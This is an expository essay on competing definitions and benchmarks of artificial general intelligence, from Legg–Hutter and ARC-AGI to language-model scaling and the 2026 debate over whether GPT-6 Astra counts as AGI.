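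Many people would agree that even a simple learner is more general than Deep Blue, but it is less clear that Legg and Hutter's measure would rank people correctly. They admit that they don't know how a human would score, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and that some learning algorithms might compare well with humans. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but those with 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score. A hospital or a law court would presumably take far more than 100 bits to describe, so an agent could perform terribly in both with almost no effect on its score.

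*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving success in a simple world more weight than success in a complicated one. Someone can accept Occam's razor as advice about guessing and still doubt that success should be weighted this way.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for an environment. Legg and Hutter reply that they were defining intelligence, not designing a test. Mathematicians similarly define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, and the definition is useful even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. A practical test would use a sample of environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe later designed such a test, in which a program generates new interactive environments for the agent.

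The other main objection is that the ranking depends on the reference machine, and using a sample doesn't fix this. Program lengths differ between computers just as the length of a sentence differs between languages. Suppose that on another machine the three environments in the table take 1, 10 and 11 bits. Without any change in either agent, the specialist still gets 0.5 but the generalist's score drops to about 0.301.

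Legg and Hutter thought the choice of reference machine mattered little, because a translation program of fixed length lets one machine run another's programs, so complexities can differ by at most that length. But a translator of only ten bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any behaviour a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. They also proved that on another machine AIXI scores close to zero while other agents score close to one.

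To give a high score to an agent that does nothing, Leike and Hutter choose a machine on which a very short program describes a world that behaves normally until the agent acts, then never gives another reward. Because its program is so short, this world has enough weight in the score that the agent does nearly as well as possible overall by never acting. Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "highly subjective".

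Two researchers who agree on a reference machine will still agree on the ranking, but Legg and Hutter wanted a universal measure so that nobody would have to make that choice.

### Skill acquisition and the ARC benchmarks

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Suppose one program reaches grandmaster level after 44 million games of chess, the number AlphaZero played, and another reaches the same level after 1,000. Chollet would call the second program more intelligent, provided its developers hadn't built in more knowledge of chess. His measure accounts for what a system knew at the start, how much it practiced and how different the new tasks are from the old ones.

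He also describes how far a system's competence can extend beyond what it has met before:

- **No generalisation:** a tic-tac-toe program that checks every possible game never faces anything new.
- **Local generalisation:** a program trained on photographs of cats and dogs can classify new photographs of cats and dogs.
- **Broad generalisation:** a robot can make coffee in any kitchen, including when something happens that its makers didn't foresee.
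- **Extreme generalisation:** a person can take up entirely new kinds of task in almost any field of human life.

To test for generality, Chollet requires situations that are new to both the system and its developers. Otherwise the developers could prepare the answers themselves.

He published a benchmark with the paper, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI-1. Each task contains a few pairs of small coloured grids. An unstated rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the input grid in each pair into the output grid, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to another input. The tasks require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object and basic geometry. Every task is different, so memorised answers don't help, and a handful of examples is too few for ordinary statistical learning.

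People take about 30 seconds per task on the first ARC-AGI benchmark, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). In a 2020 competition with 913 teams, the winning program solved about 20% of the tasks by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5%, using a network that trained further on each task's examples before answering. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids, but its rules combine several steps. People need about five minutes per task, and the best entry in that year's competition scored 24%.

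ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, consists of simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but must work out without instructions what the keys do and how to win. The first level of each game is easy so that players can discover the basics, which later levels combine. The designers left out numbers, letters and cultural conventions such as green for "go".

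The score for a level depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = [min(1.15, h/a)]²,

where a is the number of actions the AI system takes and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who finished that level. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 0.25, and one that needs ten times as many gets 0.01. Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths, so a system that finishes only the first three levels, each with twice the baseline number of actions, gets (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 0.25, or 10%. The square makes it hard to get a good score by blindly trying everything.

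This is a fairly direct test of Chollet's idea, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expresses the hope that it will allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn. But it measures only one kind of efficiency. It doesn't count thinking between moves, so a system may compute for hours before making a move that a person makes in a second. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on the ARC benchmarks differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

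The foundation says that humans can solve all of the games. It gave each game to ten people and kept it if at least two of them finished, though many games had six or more solvers. A typical person might therefore not finish every game. The human baseline also leaves out people who gave up on a level, which makes it harder to match than an average player's performance.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the broader objection that the ARC benchmarks may measure aptitude at one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. Someone could excel at finding rules in coloured grids and still be unable to calm an angry customer. Chollet's definition covers both skills, but the benchmarks test only the puzzles. A low score is therefore stronger evidence than a high one, because a system that can't learn a simple game that ordinary people pick up in minutes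 probably doesn't learn as people do, but one that can may still fail at other tasks.

### Adaptation

Pei Wang, who designed the NARS architecture, defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources. A real system has to act before it has all the facts and before it has finished thinking. AIXI's unlimited computing power gives it the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, but would also put it outside Wang's definition.

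In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), Michael Timothy Bennett objects that Legg, Hutter and Chollet all treat intelligence as a property of software. Whether a program succeeds also depends on the hardware that runs it and on its surroundings, including the people who judge the result, so he thinks it is pointless to rate the program alone. He would compare whole systems by the tasks they can complete, and count system A as more adaptable than system B if A can complete every task that B can and some others.

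That rule avoids having to choose weights, but it leaves most pairs of systems unranked. A chess program and a translation program each do something the other can't, so neither counts as more adaptable. Bennett's threshold for AGI is a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an "artificial scientist" would have to choose its own questions, plan and carry out useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and decide when to stop exploring and use what it knows. He also wants it to learn from little data and use little energy. Most people would not meet this standard without training.

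### Practical definitions

An infinite sum or a definition of adaptation is of little use to a company or government that wants to know how close AGI is. Several researchers have proposed definitions that can be applied to actual systems, but according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), no test is generally accepted. One of the simplest proposed tests is Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage's list of ten very different tasks. They would treat success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality.

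Nilsson thought human-level AI could do most paid work, so he proposed the employment test, which measures progress by the fraction of jobs that AI programs can do acceptably. Machines need only have the potential to automate the jobs, because employers might keep human workers for other reasons, and some jobs disappear without being automated, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. OpenAI's later definition of AGI also refers to economically valuable work.

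MIRI suggested in 2013 that testers could make the employment test precise by listing important jobs and choosing a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a lorry licence. It conceded that this is a bit unfair, because probably no single person could pass every exam. Exams also leave out much of what employees do. A new lawyer who has passed the bar exam still needs months to learn how a particular firm works.

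The "Levels of AGI" grid of Morris and colleagues (2023) also classifies systems by what they can do, whether or not anyone uses them. Its general column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, which makes it closer to Chollet's view than a long list of jobs would be. But Morris and colleagues did not provide a standard set of tests, so two people can place the same system at different levels.

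*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores AI systems on ten domains taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of data on human mental tests. The domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each is worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

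GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. The separate scores are more informative than the total because they show this kind of imbalance. The equal weights are hard to defend. Speed counts as much as reasoning, and a deaf mathematician would lose points for auditory processing despite clearly having general intelligence. Borrowing the domains from studies of people is also risky. Hernández-Orallo warns that abilities may appear together in humans only because of how the human brain works.

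*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Google DeepMind, 2026) also lists ten abilities: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. It proposes comparing a system with the range of human scores on each ability, using tests that developers have not seen. This produces a profile instead of a single percentage. The approach fits Hernández-Orallo's advice to test abilities and avoids having to weight them, but someone still has to decide how low the weakest ability can be before the system no longer counts as general.

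### One system under different definitions

Suppose a system is excellent at mathematics and coding and about as good as an educated adult at other mental work. It can learn during a session but afterwards forgets everything that happened in it. If it spent last week working on a company's software, this week it has to learn that software again.

| Definition or test | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
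| Mathematics or coding benchmark | Passes | Each problem stands alone |
| Legg–Hutter measure | Probably scores well, but there is no pass mark | Simple environments dominate the sum |
| Learning any skill as efficiently as people do | Fails | Some skills take people months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Could pass | A game fits into one session |
| Adaptation with limited resources | Adapts, but only briefly | Nothing carries over to the next session |
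| Artificial scientist | Fails | Research builds on earlier experiments |
| Employment test | Passes for some jobs | Many employees have to learn at work |
| Competent AGI on the 2023 grid | Probably fails | Generality includes learning new skills |
| Ten-domain score | Fails with up to 90% | No points for storing long-term memories |
| Google DeepMind's ten abilities | Uneven profile | Weak on memory and some kinds of learning |

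Chollet's definition and his benchmark give different results for this system. It can't acquire every skill that a person can, because nobody learns the violin or a large codebase in one sitting. But it could do very well on ARC-AGI-3, where each game is new and takes about twenty minutes at most. The result of the employment test also depends on how people run it. The system might pass all of MIRI's vocational exams, which take a day each, and still be useless in half of the jobs.

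Hendrycks and colleagues say that a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limits it. Its developers could give it a file of notes to read at the start of each session, which would help with facts, such as which parts of a program have bugs, but would be less useful for skills that people acquire through practice. Hendrycks and colleagues think such aids cover up a missing ability. The AGI roadmap of Adams and colleagues is stricter than most of these definitions because it requires the system to learn incrementally while it works.

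An employer might not care whether the memory is in the system or in a file. The difference matters a good deal to someone who wants to know if the system has human breadth, because a person who needed written instructions every Monday to recognise her own work would have a serious disability.

### Training for the test

Once a test of generality becomes important, developers have a reason to prepare for it. This has happened many times, in a cycle that Hernández-Orallo calls "challenge-solve-and-replace". The Winograd Schema Challenge, for instance, tested common sense with sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" refers to. Several systems did well by exploiting patterns in the wording. Researchers replaced the challenge with a much larger one, Winogrande, and new language models soon did well on that too.

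The early ARC benchmarks had secret test tasks, but those tasks resembled the public ones. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks this allowed a new kind of shortcut. A model can generate millions of similar tasks, solve them, check the answers and train on the solutions that work, until few of the secret tasks are unfamiliar. As evidence, the Foundation reports that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's own numbering of colours in its reasoning, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. This shows that the model had seen a lot of ARC data, but not how much that training raised its score or whether Google did it deliberately.

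The designers of ARC-AGI-3 made practice less useful. Only 25 of its 135 games are public, and these are easier than the secret ones and work differently. The ARC Prize Foundation also tries to exclude systems that use software written specially for the benchmark. On one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with such software, but on another game it scored 0% either way. The software's developers had evidently supplied a strategy that suited the first game, so the higher score partly measured their own intelligence.

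This line is hard to draw fairly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. Neither setting contains any advice about the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September 2026 a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on which of two such set-ups the testers used.

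A test can remain useful even when developers train a system for it. Students who prepare for a mathematics exam often learn mathematics, and training a system on thousands of different games may make it better at learning in general. Testers can check this by giving the system unfamiliar tasks of another kind, such as learning an invented language or running a laboratory instrument it hasn't used before. If its scores rise on those tasks too, the training has produced a broader ability, but if they rise only on games like the ones it practised, the test now measures only skill at such games.

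Hernández-Orallo describes one way to build this check into a test from the start. In the Animal-AI Olympics, which borrowed tasks from research on animal intelligence, the organisers gave developers a virtual world in which to train their systems however they liked, and revealed the tasks only after training had ended. Developers could still guess that the tasks would resemble well-known animal experiments. The tasks are also a surprise only once, so organisers need new ones each time, which makes it hard to compare systems from different years.

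## Large language models and the dispute over whether AGI has arrived

Large language models do not fit neatly into either the incremental or the revolutionary approach. Developers first train them on one narrow task, predicting the next token of a text, and measure their performance precisely. Yet these models can translate, write programs and answer questions about law or chemistry, and some prominent people in the industry believe AGI has arrived.

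### What a model has to learn to predict text

In this first stage, called pretraining, the model works through an enormous amount of text and at each point gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its score is the loss,

L = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N],

where N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training makes many small adjustments to the model's parameters to reduce L. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e^L. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

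Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes pretraining as building a compressor, a mathematically equivalent task. An ideal code uses log₂(1/p) bits for a token to which the model assigns probability p, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1000 takes about ten. Better predictions therefore produce a smaller file. Pachocki thinks that most techniques in modern AI harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining.

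Learning to predict text teaches a model grammar, because "are" is more likely than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". To continue "The capital of Australia is", the model also needs a fact, and to continue "17 × 23 =", it must have memorised the answer or be able to multiply. If a detective story ends with the name of the murderer, a model that uses the clues will give that name a higher probability than one that doesn't. People write about almost everything they do, so predicting a large enough collection of text tests a great many abilities with a single loss function.

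This doesn't guarantee that a model learns the ability instead of a shortcut. But there are 810,000 addition problems with two three-digit numbers, and a model with limited room to memorise answers can predict more of the answers by learning a procedure.

A language model's average loss per token is a poor guide to which abilities it has learned. Suppose that 100 tokens in every million are answers to arithmetic problems, and that the model raises the probability it gives each correct token from 1% to 99%. The model has learned arithmetic, but its average loss falls by only 100 × ln 99 / 1,000,000, or about 0.0005, which hardly anyone would notice.

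Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, calls language an "AGI-complete" task, one that opens the way to a much broader capacity. Language doesn't have this role in people, since some who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not separate in this way in language models.

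His term recalls the older idea of AI-complete problems, but the claim is different. Supporters of that idea thought a machine would have to solve one such problem completely before it could solve the rest. Language models became able to do many kinds of tasks while their predictions were still far from perfect, so partial mastery of prediction seems to bring partial mastery of many other tasks.

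### From GPT-2 to reasoning models

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, was the first model to make this breadth obvious. Alec Radford and colleagues trained it on about eight million web pages, then tried it on tasks without further training. To get a summary, they added "TL;DR:" to the end of an article, because people online often write a summary after those letters. GPT-2's summaries were crude, and it answered only about 4% of a set of factual questions. It could translate a little French into English, although the researchers had tried to remove non-English pages from its training data. GPT-2 did these tasks badly compared with specialised programs, but nobody had built it for any of them.

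GPT-3, released in 2020, had much the same design as GPT-2 but more than a hundred times as many parameters, 175 billion in all. Its developers found that it could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. It got every two-digit addition in their test right, about 80% of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. A version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of the two-digit additions right. When the developers searched the training text for the three-digit additions in their test, they found fewer than 1% of them, and some of GPT-3's errors looked like failures to carry a one, so it had probably not memorised the answers.

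A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given, so it may respond to a question with more questions, as if completing an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of its own answers. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the full-size GPT-3.

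This later stage relies largely on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful and honest, and that the pretraining loss measures none of this. Jared Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

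From 2024, developers used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models. The model works through a mathematics or programming problem at length, software checks the answer, and training reinforces the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and the reasoning model o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

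Today's models are therefore products of reinforcement learning as well as next-token prediction. But reinforcement learning can reward a correct proof only if the model sometimes writes one, and a network with random parameters would essentially never do so. Pretraining gives the model enough breadth to get some answers right, and reinforcement learning builds on those answers.

### Larger models and better algorithms

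AI companies have spent huge sums on computing power, so it is natural to suppose that scale explains most of the progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the contribution of scale from that of better methods. They first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model m has a capability C, each benchmark b has a difficulty D, and the expected score is

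score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100% and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. This allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77, o3 at 2.51 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 a year, so the step from GPT-4o to o3 was worth about 16 months of average progress.

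They then assumed that capability depends on training computation F as

C = k × ln F + b,

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA, each trained with the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

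The yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 (no progress) to 50, depending on which LLaMA generation is used to estimate k. The method also treats capability as a single number, although Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better at coding and worse with images than that number predicted.

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. He also writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵. If that is roughly right, those Claude models used at most about five times as much computation as GPT-4. Kaplan has access to data that outsiders lack, but only for one company.

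Scale and algorithms are also hard to separate, because some improvements are worthwhile only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new network design saves 10% of the computation in a small run but makes a large run four times as efficient. A company that never built large models would see little reason to adopt the design, while one that did build them might credit all of the gain to the algorithm.

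In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Thirteen models are a small sample, and OpenAI measured the loss on its own program code, so the acceleration may be smaller for other kinds of text. Still, the acceleration is hard to reconcile with the common claim that pretraining had stopped yielding much improvement. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures because closed laboratories rarely release such evidence.

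### Which approach the models vindicate

Supporters of the incremental approach can claim credit for much of this success. Researchers had a fixed task, held-out text and a numerical score, and they improved the score year after year without waiting for a theory of the mind, mostly by enlarging and refining an existing design.

But the usual incremental argument was that researchers would improve separate abilities and engineers would then combine them. GPT-3's abilities, including arithmetic and translation, developed together from one training objective. Its developers discovered these abilities by testing it, and they avoided the problem of combining narrow programs. Combination came later, when developers gave language models access to calculators, search engines and other software. The model itself determines when to use these tools, much as Nilsson imagined for his "habile" systems.

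The people who aimed at general intelligence can claim credit for choosing next-word prediction as the task. It was useful in phone keyboards and speech recognition, but nobody would have trained GPT-3 just to improve a keyboard. OpenAI wanted general ability and had come to believe that this task would produce it. Marcus Hutter had seen the connection earlier, and in 2006 he began offering a prize for compressing part of Wikipedia because he thought that compressing text well requires intelligence. But the cognitive architectures that filled much of the AGI literature in those years contributed very little to language models.

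People who saw GPT-2 as a step towards AGI may have committed Dreyfus's first-step fallacy, since in 2019 they had little reason to expect more steps of the same kind to work. They had more reason by 2020, when Kaplan and his colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as models, data and computation grew, by roughly 11% for each tenfold increase in computation. This is close to the evidence Dreyfus wanted, although the curve predicted only the loss, not whether a larger model would be able to add or write programs.

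The approach with the best record therefore combines a general aim with incremental improvement on one very general task, a combination that neither stereotype describes. But most researchers who answered a survey in early 2025 doubted that this approach would lead all the way to AGI.

### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, asked 24 experienced researchers to write a report on the future of AI research and surveyed its wider community for it. According to AAAI (2025), 475 people responded. About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Of all respondents, 53% came from North America, 20% from Asia and 19% from Europe.

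*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76% of those who answered the survey's question thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Asked to choose what the field should aim for, 77% gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly. About 70% opposed the idea of halting AGI research until there was a way to control such systems fully.

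The choice between safety and AGI is slightly odd, because a researcher could want an AGI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. The answers show what people would prioritize, but not how many of them want AGI.

The sample has weaknesses too. Respondents chose whether to take part and could skip whole topics. Only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied systems, so the figures on AGI may represent far fewer than 475 people. University researchers were less likely than company staff to have seen unreleased models, though they had less financial stake in the answer.

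Many respondents seem to have expected that something new would be needed. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, meaning explicit rules and logic of the kind McCarthy favoured. Three quarters of those who answered the questions on embodiment thought it important for the future of AI research. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel itself listed abilities that the systems of the time lacked, including long-term planning, continual learning, structured memory of past episodes and causal reasoning.

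TechSpot reported that Stuart Russell of Berkeley, a member of the panel, criticised the vast investment in scaling, whose benefits he thought had already levelled off. OpenAI's loss figures are now evidence against a general plateau, but they don't quite refute Russell. He was talking about scaling in the conventional sense, and better algorithms could account for much of the recent fall in loss.

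Models have since improved in several of the areas on the panel's list. According to AGI Society, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks on a computer. It scored lower on some other tests of extended work, with 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Continual learning has improved much less. A model can keep notes, but its parameters do not ordinarily change with use.

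Models also do a growing share of AI research. Anthropic has said it may soon meet its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires capabilities to grow twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from an outside investigation that Anthropic has already met it. This complicates the survey's central question, because if today's models help to invent a better method that leads to AGI, both the 76% and their opponents could say they were right.

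So far, the doubters have been right that scale alone would not account for the progress. If Kaplan is correct, better methods mattered more than scale. But these methods mostly improved the existing kind of model, which did not gain the large symbolic component that many respondents expected. Symbolic software did become important outside the models, where it checks their proofs.

### LeCun, Sutton and Chollet

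Yann LeCun still thinks a new design is necessary. While he was at Meta, he told the news agency AFP that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", as Digital Journal reported. He has since left to build world models at his own company. One of his arguments is that a four-year-old has learned things about the physical world that nobody writes down. He estimates that the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as the text used to train the largest language models.

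The argument is stronger as an explanation of why robots lag behind than as evidence that language models can't reason. Current models also train on images and video, so LeCun's disagreement with the main companies is partly about what a model should predict. He wants it to predict an abstract summary of what will happen rather than every word or pixel.

Richard Sutton objects to the objective used to train language models. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, whereas an animal has a goal, learns what will happen when it acts, and finds out whether it succeeded. Reinforcement learning partly answers this objection, since a model trained on mathematics problems gets feedback on whether its answers were right. But that training ends when the developer releases the model, and Sutton wants agents that go on learning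 throughout their lives.

François Chollet's position is harder to classify, because language models have done so well on his tests. He has long argued that they depend too much on patterns they have already seen, and in 2025 he co-founded a company, Ndea, to combine deep learning with a search for programs. ARC Prize, the foundation behind his benchmarks, warns that even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system is an AGI. In December 2024 Chollet suggested that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer think of tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI.

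LeCun, Sutton and Chollet agree that current models learn inefficiently or stop learning too soon. Such a model could still match people at a very wide range of work, especially if developers retrain it every few months. Their objections are therefore stronger against the claim that language models learn as people do than against the claim that the models will be able to do most of what people do.

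### Claims that AGI has arrived

In October 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, published an essay called *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued that the leading language models could handle a wide range of topics, tasks and languages, and could learn new tasks from instructions or a few examples. They accepted that the models had many flaws, but said the same was true of ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers were vastly better than ENIAC, but not general in a new sense.

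Agüera y Arcas still holds this view. He told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", and that many people now confuse generality with superhuman ability or consciousness. He is describing what Morris and colleagues call Emerging AGI, the lowest level in the general column of their grid. Few people would deny that the models of 2023 belong there. People disagree about whether to call that level AGI without qualification, when most use the term for something at least as capable as a person.

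In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued that current models have general intelligence by any standard that would be reasonable to apply to people. They thought it unfair to require a machine to be perfect, know every field or be superhuman, because people count as intelligent without meeting any of these requirements.

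This is a good reply to people who conclude from one silly mistake that a model has no intelligence. It is less effective against Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who also used human abilities as the standard but marked GPT-5 down because it cannot store long-term memories, which practically every healthy person can do. A fair comparison with people has to excuse weaknesses that people share, but it may still count others, such as this one.

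The most prominent claims that AGI had arrived followed the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, an organisation that grew out of the research community around Goertzel, pointed out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Both also had a commercial interest in the claim, since NVIDIA sells the chips that AI companies need and OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had once depended on whether AGI existed.

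AGI Society responded on 10 September by comparing Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. For some of the oldest, including Turing's imitation game, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Nobody had tested Astra directly on several others. The list also includes Wozniak's test of making coffee in an unfamiliar house, and a high score in mathematics is very little evidence that a system could do that.

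Astra's most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games. It scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard set-up, which is the same for every company, and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's models. The standard set-up discards the model's private reasoning after each request, so Astra had to work out again what it had already inferred about the game. The adapter preserves that reasoning between requests. The higher score shows that Astra could learn nearly all of the games when it had access to its earlier reasoning.

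The standard set-up is better for comparing companies on equal terms, but the adapter is better for measuring Astra's abilities, since a sensible test of whether a person can learn chess wouldn't erase their memory after every move. AGI Society also cites ARC Prize's finding that Astra needed fewer moves than a typical successful human player on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that the model can learn a new kind of puzzle within a session, but not that it can retain a skill for a month.

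Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, answered Huang with the ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. An AI system would have to:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes;
- answer questions about a new novel in similar depth;
- write accurate short biographies;
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
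- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description;
- write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize;
- write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar;
- make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize;
- convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that software can check.

The pass mark of eight out of ten makes the test much harder than it may look. A system that can't write prize-winning books or screenplays must pass everything else, including the Nobel-level discovery. Most people would fail at least four of the ten tasks, so passing would be good evidence of an impressive AGI, but failing wouldn't rule out one with ordinary human abilities.

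There is evidence that Astra can do some of these tasks. It did well at learning games, and OpenAI used it to convert a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, into a form that software could verify. But a more capable internal model had found the proof. AGI Society therefore cautions against crediting one system with the achievements of several. This is a sensible rule for judging Brockman's claim, but it matters less for judging what OpenAI's systems can do together.

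Two pioneers of AGI research were unconvinced by Astra for different reasons. Ben Goertzel told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint is an odd argument against AGI, because a system can match the breadth of human ability without doing anything humans can't. The second is more serious but hard to test. It is hard to say what a creative spark would be if settling a famous open problem in mathematics doesn't require one, though Goertzel was talking about Astra, and a different model settled the problem.

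Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objected to how much data and computing power the models need. He said a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better. His standard is close to Chollet's, which also makes efficiency central. But people would not meet it, so it describes something beyond human-level AI.

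### Mathematical proofs and simple mistakes

AI systems have well surpassed most experts in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 showed that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Such proofs can be written in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, so people can verify them without trusting the model that wrote them.

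The same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are reliable at easy tasks, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers first collected questions that at least one model had got wrong. They kept those that at least three out of four people answered correctly, and wrote three close variants of each. The final test has 136 of these groups of four questions.

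Each model answered every question six times. From the results, Kelly and colleagues calculated how often each model was right on a single try and how likely it was to be right on all 16 tries, four for each of the four questions in a family.

| Model | Single try | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
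| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

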